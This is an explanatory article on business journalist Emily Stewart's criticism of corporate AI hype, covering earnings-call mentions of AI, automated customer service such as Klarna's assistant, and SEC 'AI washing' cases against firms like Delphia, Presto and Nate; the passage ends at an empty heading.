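# Emily Stewart on corporate AI hype, from Vox to Business Insider

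## Emily Stewart's business journalism and the corporate rush to AI in 2023

Emily Stewart is an American business journalist who writes about how companies and markets affect ordinary people. She worked at the news site Vox from 2017 until January 2024, when she moved to Business Insider. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months executives from chipmakers to restaurant chains were telling investors about their plans for artificial intelligence. Stewart doubted much of this talk and objected to the hype in it, meaning claims that overstated what the technology could do or earn at the time. She explained her reasons mainly in two articles, a Vox column from January 2023 about automated customer service and a Business Insider article from spring 2024 about companies that exaggerate their use of AI.

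### Career and reporting method

Stewart came to business reporting indirectly, according to Storybench's interview with her, *Vox’s Emily Stewart on the necessity of financial literacy*. She studied comparative literature at Columbia University, spent seven years in Argentina, and joined a financial technology startup, which moved her back to the United States in 2014 and then laid her off. The startup had been supplying articles to TheStreet, a financial news site, whose editors offered her freelance work around the time Donald Trump began his run for president. She recalled that newsrooms assigned their top people to cover Jeb Bush and beginners to cover Trump. She covered politics with a focus on markets and economics, then joined Vox in 2017 as a general assignment reporter who worked weekends.

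By June 2021, as Ahmed reported in *Vox taps Stewart as senior reporter for The Goods* (2021), she was writing about money and business for The Goods, Vox's section on consumer life. Vox gave her a column there the following February. The announcement, *Vox’s The Goods launches ‘The Big Squeeze’* (2022), describes a biweekly column on the small ways in which the economic system "controls and manipulates the average person". The first piece, on sports betting, begins with a parlay (a bet that pays only if several predictions all come true) that Stewart, an amateur bettor, had just placed and enjoyed. She then asks who wins when states legalize betting, what data bettors hand over, and how many of the costs come from addiction. Her later writing on customer service also begins with something most readers have done themselves.

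The premise of Stewart's column The Big Squeeze is that people "accept a lot of things in the economy as normal and fine" when they might not be. She told Storybench that the idea came from her internet service. She had only one provider to choose from in the middle of Brooklyn, so it could charge her what it liked. The lack of competition explains the harm in that example, but the premise alone does not explain every other annoyance. Stewart was open about her sympathies, summing up the column's theme as "the scam that is capitalism" and adding that this sounded lame but was, she thought, correct. Readers of her work on AI should expect her to start out suspicious of companies.

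Stewart reports by talking to people. She said she never wants to read an academic paper and would rather call its author. She also complained that economic reporters all call the same experts, who tend to be white men, and said she would not let a story run with only one type of interview in it. She recommended humility about the economy. Inflation was high at the time while employers were still hiring, and she thought the most accurate answer was that nobody was quite sure what was going on.

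In a phone interview, a researcher will often say plainly what they would hedge in a paper, and can answer questions the paper didn't address. But the reader gets a judgment without the sample, comparison group or effect size, and has to trust both the expert and the reporter's choice of expert. Stewart's articles on AI are strongest at explaining what managers and investors stand to gain, but they need outside evidence on how often something happens and how much it matters.

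Stewart left Vox at the start of 2024. *Vox senior correspondent Stewart departs* (Roush, 2024) reported her departure on January 12, and *Business Insider hires Stewart to write about business, economy* (Roush, 2024) announced her new employer ten days later. She continued to cover customer service. In September 2024, she appeared on the radio program Marketplace as a Business Insider senior correspondent and was introduced as the writer of a piece on why fewer humans answer customer service lines (Marketplace, 2024).

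### ChatGPT reaches the earnings call

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers people in text or speech. Companies had used chatbots for years, but the older ones gave scripted replies. ChatGPT runs on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, so it can respond to questions that nobody has written an answer for. It had 100 million users by February 2023, according to *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how the excitement about chatbots arose.

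Investors quickly noticed the rush to AI. In *A.I. is the star of earnings calls as mentions skyrocket 77%*, a Bloomberg article that Fortune carried on March 1, Tobin, Brown and Patnaik (2023) reported that shares in BigBear.ai, a fairly obscure company with AI in its name, had risen more than 300% since New Year. Shares in C3.ai and the media company BuzzFeed had more than doubled. Russ Mould of the investment firm AJ Bell warned that enthusiasm might lift any stock with exposure to AI, "no matter how tenuous".

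An obvious place for an executive to seek some of that enthusiasm was the quarterly earnings call, where a listed company's executives report results and answer analysts' questions. Anyone can search the transcripts of these calls for a word, and several organizations did so in 2023.

The 77% in the headline comes from Bloomberg, which compared references to AI and related terms on investor calls with the same point a year earlier. The figure was provisional because the earnings season was still under way, and the article didn't give the totals behind it. IT Brew's *AI hype is up 75% in earnings calls* reports totals from a count by MarketWatch, a financial news site, which found that executives and analysts said "AI" or "artificial intelligence" 1,770 times, up from 1,006 in the same period of 2022.

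In the MarketWatch analysis, AI came up on about 280 calls in both 2022 and 2023, but total mentions work out to roughly 3.6 per call in 2022 and 6.3 in 2023. This suggests that the first months after ChatGPT did not bring many new companies into the conversation. The increases in Bloomberg's and MarketWatch's counts are almost the same size, but that is weak confirmation because both drew on roughly the same season of calls.

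Use of the term "AI" spread to other companies later in the year. FactSet, a financial data firm, counts how many S&P 500 companies mention it at least once on their earnings calls. FactSet (2023) found 177 for the second quarter of 2023, compared with 117 for the first quarter and a five-year average of 60. The count fell to 152 for the third quarter, from a revised 180 for the second.

Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services, found a much steeper rise. Its researchers searched more than 70,000 transcripts from 10,452 companies and found about 500 mentions in the first quarter of 2022 and more than 30,000 in the third quarter of 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Accenture probably found a sixtyfold rise, rather than one of 77%, because it searched for something narrower. MarketWatch found 1,006 mentions of AI on some 280 calls in early 2022, so Accenture's 500 mentions across thousands of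 companies cannot cover AI in general. If Accenture was counting generative AI by name, almost any later use would look like a huge increase, because hardly anyone used the phrase before ChatGPT.

The broader trend also began before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows mentions of AI on earnings calls rising substantially from 2013 on. By 2020 they were twice as common as mentions of big data, cloud and machine learning combined, though slightly down from 2019. Mentions of big data peaked in 2017 and had fallen 57% by 2020. Mentions of AI have not followed the same path, though that would have been a reasonable guess in late 2023, when FactSet's number was dipping. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*, counted 337 calls for the first quarter of 2026, the most in ten years. FactSet put the share at 68% of calls for the previous quarter.

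### What a mention is worth

All of these counts measure attention to AI. A rise of about 75% in a year is good evidence that many people on the calls thought AI worth mentioning to investors, but the counts don't show whether a given company used AI or gained anything from it.

MarketWatch's tally combines very different kinds of remarks. Range Resources, a natural gas company, referred to algorithms that improve production. Dine Brands, which owns the restaurant chain Applebee's, mentioned AI-powered call centers. Equity Residential, a landlord, was explaining why its apartment markets in Seattle and San Francisco were slow to recover, and was encouraged that those cities were home to "AI and other innovations". MarketWatch's method counts that remark the same as the other two, although it was about the cities' industries rather than the company's own technology.

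Tobin and colleagues found the same mixture and sorted it informally. They wrote that many companies were simply taking advantage of the hype, some were describing what AI might do for them one day, and others had practical uses, some of which predated the hype. The fast-food company Yum! Brands was among the practical users, with AI recommending weekly orders to the managers of 3,000 Taco Bell and KFC restaurants. VeriSign, which runs internet domain registries, said ChatGPT "may" improve a tool that suggests domain names. Unfortunately, the article does not give the proportions, which a skeptic and an enthusiast would disagree about. The article also reports that for every major company that mentioned AI that quarter, scores more never used the term, and that Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs had recently banned employees from using ChatGPT.

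Even a company's sincere statements about AI may not reflect how much it spends on it. The staffing firm Robert Half told investors that AI had transformed how it selects candidates, but also that its AI spending would be roughly flat for the year.

A few companies that mention AI very often can also skew the totals. A Fortune (2023) reporter counted 82 uses of "AI" by Alphabet's executives in 60 minutes on one call in July 2023. They mentioned search, which brings in roughly 60% of the company's business, 30 times. Those 82 mentions would equal nearly 5% of MarketWatch's total for the earlier season, which covered some 280 calls. FactSet's method avoids this problem by counting each company once, but it treats one passing reference the same as 82.

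*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) tries to improve on this by using a language model to read the transcripts of about 15,000 firms and separate bare mentions from evidence of investment or results. A statement that the firm gave a coding assistant to 5,000 developers and cut code review time by 40% counts as evidence, but "We are excited about AI" does not. A second step checks that the quoted evidence appears in the transcript and that the speaker was describing the firm's own adoption rather than its products or the market. This removes cases like Equity Residential's. But the evidence is still the company's own account of itself, and an executive can invent a specific number as easily as a vague claim.

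Companies' talk about AI can be compared with evidence of what they do. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, treats the frequency of AI keywords in reports and calls as a measure of "rhetoric" only. To judge action, researchers in this field use indicators such as patents, research spending and staffing. These are imperfect too, since a firm can use AI well without patenting anything, but a wide gap between rhetoric and action at least shows which companies to examine more closely.

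### Hype and AI washing

A gap between talk and action may be hype in the sense above or in a harsher sense used by Bareis, and the difference matters for reading Stewart. Bareis defines hype as a social dynamic that people create by staging and circulating an opportunistically exaggerated and implausible promise of value. On this account, the people who drive hype are not exactly lying. Bareis borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. These people also need an audience, and Bareis counts journalists among those who give hype its traction. The definition fits some executives, but it makes bad faith and implausibility part of what hype means. Under the plainer definition, a sincere person can spread hype, and a claim that went beyond what the technology could do in 2023 may be accurate a few years later.

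The other possibility is AI washing, which means giving investors or customers a false or exaggerated impression of how a company uses AI. These claims can be checked because they concern what the company already does. The term echoes "greenwashing", or overstating environmental virtue. *SEC Chair Warns Against "AI Washing"* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, reports that Gary Gensler used it in a warning to public companies on December 5, 2023. Gensler was then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. In a video the following March, *Chair Gary Gensler on AI Washing* (2024), he gave two examples, either of which may break securities law: a firm that says it uses an AI model when it has none, and a firm that has one but does not use it as described. He ranked AI with the internet as a technology, and explained AI washing by saying that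 executives might think talking about AI will raise their share price.

The two ideas overlap, since an exaggeration about present use can be both. But an executive's wrong prediction that AI will transform banking doesn't mislead anyone about what the bank does today. Stewart published one of her two articles before Gensler's warning and the other after it. The Vox column appeared in January 2023, before Bloomberg and MarketWatch had published their counts, and covered a form of automation that customers already knew from the telephone. By the spring of 2024, she could draw on a year of corporate talk about AI and on the SEC's name for the worst of it.

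## Why companies replace customer service staff with automation

Stewart's column *When you can’t speak to the manager — or anyone* appeared in Vox on January 26, 2023. It is about the disappearance of customer service phone lines, not generative AI. It mentions AI and chatbots, but the chatbots it describes offer "canned answers" on a website.

Stewart begins with Jonathan Kiper, a New Hampshire restaurant owner who had lost his Facebook account, and with it his restaurant's page, to a hacker. He sent Facebook a picture of his driver's license, but for the last check Facebook sent a code to a phone number that the hacker had apparently changed. The business number he found led only to a recorded message referring callers to the website.

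Stewart wrote that Facebook was not unusual. Its service frustrated other people too. A month later, US Senator Baldwin and Wisconsin Attorney General Kaul (2023) complained to its parent company, Meta, about how it treated small businesses with hacked accounts. Stewart's example of Frontier Airlines is less typical. Frontier closed its phone line in November 2022, but NPR's *Frontier Airlines drops its customer service line* (2022) described this as fairly uncommon even among budget airlines. Spirit and Allegiant still had people answering calls.

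### The cost ranking

Stewart argues that companies automate customer service to save money. Ryan Buell, a professor at Harvard Business School, told her that talking to a customer face to face costs the most, followed by phone, live chat, email and finally automation. A company can therefore cut costs by moving customers down this list, even if the service gets worse at each step.

Kejia Hu, then at Vanderbilt University, told Stewart how companies had moved from phone agents to automation over time. They first limited their phone hours, then sent off-hours calls to staff offshore, and later sent all calls there. Live chat came next, often with template replies, followed by bots and AI. "It's not for service quality, it's for cost control," Hu said of the offshore stage. The pandemic sped up the shift because many companies shut their call centers, and they have since found it hard to hire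 and keep agents.

A Frontier spokesperson gave a different reason, saying that most customers preferred digital channels, according to KSL NewsRadio. That may be true, but callers to the old number heard a recorded message that began with Frontier's low fares and efficient operation, which sounds more like Hu's account.

Hu's stages overlap more than their sequence suggests. Sasha Rogelberg reported in Fortune in May 2026 that overseas call center employment was still rising fast, despite the AI boom. Around spring 2024, McKinsey partner Eric Buesing predicted in the consulting firm's *The evolution of customer care* that generative AI could halve phone volumes within five years, but added that progress had so far been slower than expected.

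Buell ranked the channels by the cost of a contact, which can be quite different from the cost of solving a problem. If a bot fails and the customer calls anyway, the company pays for both, but if the customer gives up, it pays for neither a call nor a repair. Kelley Diveto, another of Stewart's interviewees, gave up after emailing repeatedly about a broken wine fridge without success.

Stewart's argument in the column holds even if companies only want to spend less on staff and aren't trying to frustrate people. The journalist Chris Colin comes close to saying that they do it on purpose. In 99% Invisible's *Your Call Is Important to Us*, he calls long hold times a form of "sludge" because companies could hire enough people to shorten them. But a company that only wanted to save money on staff would also have long hold times.

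### Costs that companies may miss

A company that closes its call center can see the savings in its budget, but Stewart argued that the drawbacks are easier to miss. Customers who call about a product may reveal faults in it, and fixing those faults will eventually reduce complaints. Customers who can't reach anyone may lose trust and go elsewhere.

Others get angry. Stewart wrote that companies have trained people to behave badly, because being difficult often works. Callers ask for a supervisor at once and shout at workers who did nothing wrong, which makes those workers harder to keep. Customers also complain on social media, and Hu said an airline might give vouchers for a delay only to the passengers who post about it. Similarly, when Stewart contacted Facebook, Uber and Tidal about individual customers for her reporting, all three asked for the customers' details so they could try to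 help.

Most of this is expert reasoning and anecdote, but there are experiments on trust. Michelle Shell, then at Boston University, told Stewart that even a small button for reaching a real agent puts people at ease, whether or not they press it. Shell, who now publishes as Michelle Kinch, had studied this with Buell, and a journal published their work two years after the column.

Kinch and Buell (2025), in *Mitigating the Negative Effects of Customer Anxiety*, ran a field experiment at a US credit union that was introducing online loan applications. According to Kinch's *When Self-Service Backfires*, they randomly divided more than 300 applicants into three groups. One heard nothing until the decision, another received text messages about the review, and the third received the same messages plus a loan officer's number and an invitation to call. Among approved applicants, 80% of those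 invited to call took the loan, compared with 64% of those who weren't. The messages alone did slightly worse than silence, perhaps because they reminded people that someone was judging them. Each group had only about 100 applicants, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

In a laboratory study, participants invested an imaginary $100,000 for retirement. Those facing bad markets felt better about their decisions and the company if they could chat with another person, though few did. The option didn't help people whose anxiety came from a stressful movie clip rather than from investing. The finding supports Shell's remark in the column for services that are themselves worrying, such as loans and investments, but it may not hold for a problem like a late parcel. The experiments tested self-service websites, not generative AI, which can at least answer a worried customer's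 questions.

### An invented example

Shell asked how a company could weigh lost trust against "the hard dollars that we know we're saving". An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a company moves 100,000 contacts, each from a different customer, from phone calls at $8 to bot chats at $0.50, which saves it $750,000. Suppose also that some customers leave because of the change, and that each was worth $400 to the company.

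| Share who leave because of the change | Value lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400,000 | $350,000 gain |
| 1.875% | $750,000 | Break-even |
| 2% | $800,000 | $50,000 loss |
| 3% | $1,200,000 | $450,000 loss |

The break-even share is the saving per contact divided by the value of a customer, here $7.50 / $400. If each customer were worth $4,000, the company would lose money once about 0.2% left, while at $40 it could lose almost 19% before that happened. If customers have no alternative, as with Stewart's internet provider in Brooklyn, few will leave however bad the service gets. The costs her column says companies miss should therefore deter companies from automating mainly when they have valuable customers and strong competitors.

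The company knows the $7.50 in advance, but it would need an experiment to learn how many customers leave because of the bot. It could keep the phone line for a random group of customers and compare how many leave with and without it. If 10% of customers leave in an ordinary year, two groups of 1,000 will often differ by a percentage point or more by chance, which is too much noise to tell whether the bot's effect exceeds the break-even point of 1.9%. Groups of 10,000 would be large enough.

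By the same numbers, Shell's button looks cheap. If 5% of the bot's 100,000 customers used it to make an $8 call, the calls would cost $40,000, which the company would get back by keeping 100 of those customers.

### Klarna's assistant

Generative AI could improve this trade for both companies and customers. If a bot solves more problems at a similar price, fewer customers will have a reason to leave. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known attempt at this.

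OpenAI, which supplies the AI behind Klarna's customer service assistant, lists the assistant's first-month results in its customer story *Klarna*. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes instead of 11, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and were about as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Klarna estimated that the assistant would add $40 million to profit in 2024. The announcement sent shares in the call center operator Teleperformance tumbling, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

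The companies reported these figures themselves, and none of them is a resolution rate, the share of problems the bot solves. The bot may handle a chat without solving the customer's problem. Repeat inquiries are a closer measure, but they also fall when customers give up. In the invented example, if a third of the bot chats still ended in an $8 call, the savings would fall from $750,000 to about $483,000 and the break-even share from 1.9% to 1.2%.

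The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried Klarna's customer service bot in 2024 and found it "underwhelming" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). It didn't make things up, but it recited Klarna's documents and quickly handed the conversation to a person. Orosz called it a filter in front of customer support, though it did let people through, unlike the systems in Stewart's column.

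In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He said customers would always be able to reach a human. His account is close to what Shell had warned about. But at that point, the return to human agents consisted of two freelancers in a new pilot program. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and wasn't replacing most employees who left. Klarna had also never stopped using people, since it still had outsourced human agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

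By November 2025 Siemiatkowski was claiming that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, pointed out that Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. Spending rose 19% while the number of active users grew 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Klarna may well have saved money, but the drop is much smaller than one might expect from replacing 853 agents. The $60 million figure depends on what Klarna would have spent without the assistant, which outsiders can't observe.

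Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called Klarna almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said customers had complained of generic answers and of a bot that couldn't deal with complicated questions. Klarna said satisfaction had not dropped, and both claims could be true. Leggett also said that many of the questions Klarna gets are simple and repetitive, and a bot that answers those well can earn a good average score while failing the smaller number of people with difficult problems. Kiper's hacked account would probably have been one of those difficult problems.

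Klarna is still pursuing AI. In November 2026 it opened a waitlist for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage, which it announced in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

### When a bot is enough, and when people pay for a human

A bot that immediately answers a question about a forgotten password or a delivery is often better than a person who answers after an hour on hold. Klarna's assistant works around the clock in more than 35 languages, which would be expensive to match with staff. Shoppers at L'Oréal's YSL Beauty and Kiehl's now use AI to track orders and get answers, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The 64% is the drop in handling time per case, which came partly from tools for human advisers, and doesn't measure shoppers' satisfaction.

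Bots can also create problems. Ivanova noted that Air Canada had to give a customer back $880 after its chatbot invented a refund policy, even though the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the bot. Robert M. Kaplan, a Stanford scholar, wrote in an opinion piece for the news site Lookout that Costco's system canceled his appliance order because his account was under Robert and the order was under Bob. He spent almost an hour with a chatbot before reaching the person who found the problem. After further cancellations, the sale had ended and the price was nearly $700 higher. But Kaplan acknowledged that AI answers routine questions well.

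Surveys suggest that most people want phone support to remain available. In McKinsey's *Call me maybe* (2024), 94% of baby boomers and 71% of Gen Z respondents listed live phone conversations among their favorite kinds of support. Respondents could pick several, so these numbers don't show that people would rather call than chat about every problem. Kaplan cites another survey in which 82% preferred a human to AI, but that general preference doesn't show how long people would wait to reach a person.

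Some companies have started to charge customers for easy access to a human agent. Stewart returned to the subject in a 2024 Business Insider article, which FutureParty, a business and culture newsletter, summarized on September 5. The newsletter highlighted her description of talking to a human agent as "a privilege, not a right" and her examples of Best Buy, Fidelity and Yelp, which put easy access to people behind a paywall.

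Stewart gave more examples in a Marketplace interview later that month (Ryssdal and Terenzio, 2024, *Calling customer service?*). Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile charged customers $5 or $10 to pay a bill through an agent. Some investment firms offered a specialized phone adviser only to people who invested $50,000. Stewart said she'd probably pay $10 to sort out a missing $500 rug, but for something she cared about less, she might just dispute the charge on her credit card.

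These fees add to the argument of her 2023 column. In the invented example, a $10 fee would more than cover an $8 call, so the company could keep both its phone line and its savings. Customers who can't or won't pay would still get the bot.

Citing McKinsey, Stewart also told Marketplace that Gen Z customers want to talk to a person when they buy premium products, and that they call as often as baby boomers do. But the comparison with boomers in McKinsey's *Call me maybe* comes from a single company's customers. Only a quarter of Gen Z respondents said they expected live phone support from premium brands.

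## How companies overstate their use of AI

Stewart criticized companies' AI announcements in a spring 2024 article for Business Insider's Discourse section, which runs pieces with a point of view. She began with predictions about AI's future, from killing everyone to fading like the metaverse, and then said one thing was certain: "Almost everyone is a little bit lying about it at the moment."

"Almost everyone" is too strong as a count of companies. Stewart cites a Goldman Sachs analysis in which a record 36% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on their fourth-quarter earnings calls. The other 64% didn't mention AI on those calls, so they can't have lied about it there. The record wasn't much of an increase either, since 36% of the index is about 180 companies, the number FactSet counted for the second quarter of 2023. Stewart soon narrows the charge, writing that most companies aren't accused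 of breaking the law but are "definitely posturing". Her examples range from statements that a regulator found false to guesses by people who may well believe them.

### False statements

The strongest examples are two investment advisers that settled charges with the SEC in March 2024. According to the SEC (2024), the Toronto firm Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI learned from clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". It made such claims in regulatory filings, in a press release and on its website, but it didn't have the technology. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely claimed to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and to offer AI-driven forecasts on its platform.

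Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In a finding unrelated to AI, the SEC said Global Predictions had also falsely claimed to offer tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments at a loss to reduce a tax bill.

Both firms were advertising to clients, whereas most of Stewart's article is about companies trying to impress shareholders. When he announced the settlements, Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, warned listed companies to be just as careful. The cases show that the SEC will punish a false claim about AI even if it appears only on a website or social media, but not how many companies make such claims.

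### Weak links and vague promises

Angelo Zino, an analyst at CFRA Research, told Stewart about companies "who want to be part of the story". He imagined a maker of hard disk drives that reports growing orders related to AI, although it "isn't necessarily an AI play". Such a company could report its orders truthfully and still give a false idea of how much its business depends on AI. Stewart also mentions companies that went to Nvidia's four-day conference in San Jose hoping that some of the chipmaker's glamour would help them hire.

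Zino's example looks different after 2025, when the hard-disk makers Seagate and Western Digital were among the best-performing stocks in the S&P 500 because AI data centers needed so much storage. A company's weak link to AI can become a strong one, and an investor who dismissed every such company as a pretender would have missed a large gain.

Stewart came across a milder case herself when a bank executive touted her firm's work on generative AI. Expecting something big, Stewart pressed her for details and learned that the bank was figuring out how AI could help call center workers look up information. Stewart thought this might be nice for new employees but wasn't "game-changing". The executive answered plainly when asked, and the exaggeration lay mostly in what the term "generative AI" led a listener to expect.

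In the article, Stewart says that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, talks about AI in nebulous and sometimes overstated terms. Following the technology writer Ed Zitron, she cites his claims that his kids have more AI friends than human friends and that AI will replace almost everything marketing agencies do. The first must also have been a forecast, since Altman's first child was born in 2025. As she reports them, neither forecast has a deadline, so it's hard to say when it would count as wrong.

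Yet Stewart also writes that Altman isn't being disingenuous. She finds bold claims about AI's effects on society presumptuous because nobody is sure what the technology can do now, let alone later. Scott Kessler of the research firm Third Bridge made a similar point to her, attributing the industry's "grandiosity" partly to people not knowing what is achievable or when. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was less charitable. He saw some impressive achievements in ChatGPT, but he called its release a brilliant marketing campaign and said OpenAI had hyped it as much as possible to raise money and attract talent, though Altman could have had these motives and still been sincere.

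A lie is normally a statement that the speaker thinks is false. Delphia presumably knew what software it had, so its claims fit that definition. The bank executive's and Altman's don't, and the hard disk maker's might. Zitron, in *Put Up Or Shut Up*, makes the harsher charge that "company after company simply lies" about the power of AI. Stewart's "a little bit lying" is gentler but less precise, because it covers honest optimists as well as frauds. The difference matters to investors, who have a good reason to sell their shares if a company made up its AI but learn very little from finding out that its chief executive is an optimist.

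### What executives gain by mentioning AI

Much like Gensler, Stewart thinks companies overstate their use of AI because executives know investors are eager for it. That eagerness showed in 2023, when the bank Societe Generale estimated that the S&P 500 would have been down 2% for the year without the popular AI stocks, instead of up 8%, according to Barchart. That August, Slashdot's *CEOs Extol Benefits of AI on Earnings Calls* (2023) quoted Bryant VanCronkhite, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, on a joke going around that a company only had to say "AI" and its stock would jump. He added that some companies claiming to do AI were still working out the basics of automation.

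A study by the stock research site WallStreetZen seemed to confirm the joke. Business Insider's *This chart shows how AI hype has taken over the stock market* (2023) reported that shares in companies that mentioned AI with their earnings rose 4.6% on average, about twice as much as shares in other companies.

But a gap of this size can appear even if talking about AI has no effect on share prices. Suppose that, among 500 companies, 100 are technology firms whose shares rise 8% and 400 are other firms whose shares rise 2%, whether or not they mention AI. If 80 of the technology firms and 100 of the others mention it, the companies that did so will have gained 4.7% on average, and those that didn't 2.4%. The whole difference comes from technology firms being more likely to mention AI. A better test would compare similar companies in the hours after their calls and account for how good their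 results were.

By late 2025 the pattern had reversed. FactSet counted a record number of calls citing AI between September and December, but the companies that mentioned it gained less than those that didn't, according to Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray*. This comparison has the same weakness as WallStreetZen's. Still, if mentioning AI reliably raised the share price, the result shouldn't have reversed. Perhaps mentioning it worked for a while in 2023 and then stopped, since it does little to set a company apart when most large companies do it.

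Acemoglu offered Stewart another explanation, "some sort of a cascade" in which a medium or large company that isn't talking about integrating generative AI looks behind the times. In economics, a cascade happens when people copy what others visibly do instead of relying on what they know themselves. Executives in a cascade mention AI to avoid looking outdated, so they will keep doing it even if their share price doesn't move. A cascade would also help explain why so many of the remarks are vague, since executives who only want to avoid standing out can mention AI without saying anything impressive about it.

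The cascade fits the later record better than the joke does, though not perfectly. In May 2024, soon after Stewart's article, Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Buzz Has Faded on Company Earnings Calls* reported that large US and European companies were mentioning AI far less than in the previous four earnings seasons. Even if silence about AI had been embarrassing, executives seem to have felt free to say less that spring. FactSet's later counts show that the drop didn't last.

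Many executives may also have meant what they said. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more than fivefold increase after ChatGPT in the number of sentences about AI on earnings calls, most of them positive. Executives could have made these positive statements out of calculation, conformity or sincere enthusiasm, and the transcripts alone don't show which.

### Presto, Nate and Kubient

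Several later cases fit the word "lying" better than most of Stewart's examples do. The best documented concerns Presto Automation, which sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's January 2025 order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, found that Presto had misled investors between November 2021 and May 2023.

Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech recognition from another company, Hi Auto, but Presto's filings called it "our technology". Presto then began installing its own system and told investors that it eliminated human order taking. The software transcribed the customer's speech and read back a confirmation, but a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India entered the order from the transcript. The original version needed a worker for every order. An improved version, which Presto began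 testing in June 2023, still needed one for about 70% of orders.

Presto also advertised a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. This rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in the Philippines had typed in could pass as automatic. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that its own technology averaged 85% even by this definition. Who typed in the orders mattered to investors because the AI was supposed to remove the cost of paying those workers.

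In January 2023 one Presto executive objected that the company was quoting 95% accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Four months later Presto raised another $9.5 million, on top of the $55.5 million that investors had put in when it went public. It corrected its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but didn't fine it, after considering its poor finances and the changes it had made. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, said this might be the SEC's first AI washing action against a company that files regular reports with the agency.

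One of the laws the order relies on covers misleading statements made through negligence, so the SEC didn't need to prove that Presto intended to deceive, and the order doesn't accuse it of lying. The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for checking that the filings were accurate. The executives' messages make it hard to blame everything on carelessness, but a company can break the law on AI claims without anyone there lying.

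The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, deliberately deceived investors, raising over $42 million by telling them that the app used AI to complete purchases without human involvement. According to the complaint, he knew that contract workers were entering many of the orders by hand and that the app could not use AI to complete purchases. Morris (2025) reported for Fortune that the workers were in the Philippines and Romania.

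At the same time, prosecutors in New York indicted Saniger for securities fraud and wire fraud. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) says that he sold some of his own shares to an investor, while Nate's investors lost tens of millions of dollars. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported his not-guilty plea that December. Leiva (2025), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, calls the two actions the first AI washing cases under the Trump administration, which suggests that enforcement didn't depend on Gensler.

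At least one executive has gone to prison. The advertising technology company Kubient told investors when it went public that its AI caught about 300% more ad fraud than competing products. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary of the SEC's account, the company had not analyzed any actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to separate criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day.

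Many of the claims in these cases are older than ChatGPT. Delphia's began in 2019 and Presto's in 2021, and the allegations about Nate cover 2019 to December 2022. Only the claims by Global Predictions clearly belong to the rush that Stewart was writing about. So the cases are good evidence that companies will make false claims about AI to attract money, but they can't show that ChatGPT made this more common. Enforcement was also slow. The SEC's order against Presto came 20 months after the last misleading statement it covers, and the charges against Saniger came more than two years after the period covered by the complaint. If those delays are typical, regulators may not act until 2027 or later on false claims from 2025 and 2026, when far more companies were talking about AI.

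## Whether AI products deliver business value

In the rest of her Business Insider article, Stewart has doubts about whether AI works, whether the companies selling it make money, and whether the companies buying it benefit. The answers can differ, since a chatbot that makes mistakes may still sell well, and a tool that works may cost its buyer more than it saves.

She based her doubts about the technology on two products. ChatGPT still tended to "make stuff up", and Google's Gemini was having a messy release. Critics called Gemini "woke" and biased, and it seemingly couldn't give a clear answer on whether Elon Musk was better or worse than Adolf Hitler. These were real faults, but they don't show how often either product failed, and they are weak evidence about later models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported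 a good reception and a growing market share for Google's Neon model, which came out that November.

Stewart quoted CFRA analyst Angelo Zino, who said many companies weren't showing their AI revenue "because it's still so small". Microsoft gave few figures for Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. The Information had reported that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were telling sales executives to restrain their pitches. Stewart argued that adding AI to a product doesn't necessarily make it useful enough for many customers to pay a lot for it.

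Daron Acemoglu described ChatGPT as brilliant marketing that contained some impressive achievements. These two judgments are compatible because they concern different questions. The marketing helps explain why so many people tried ChatGPT, and the achievements concern what it can do, but a bank would need other evidence to decide whether to buy it.

### The bank's lookup tool

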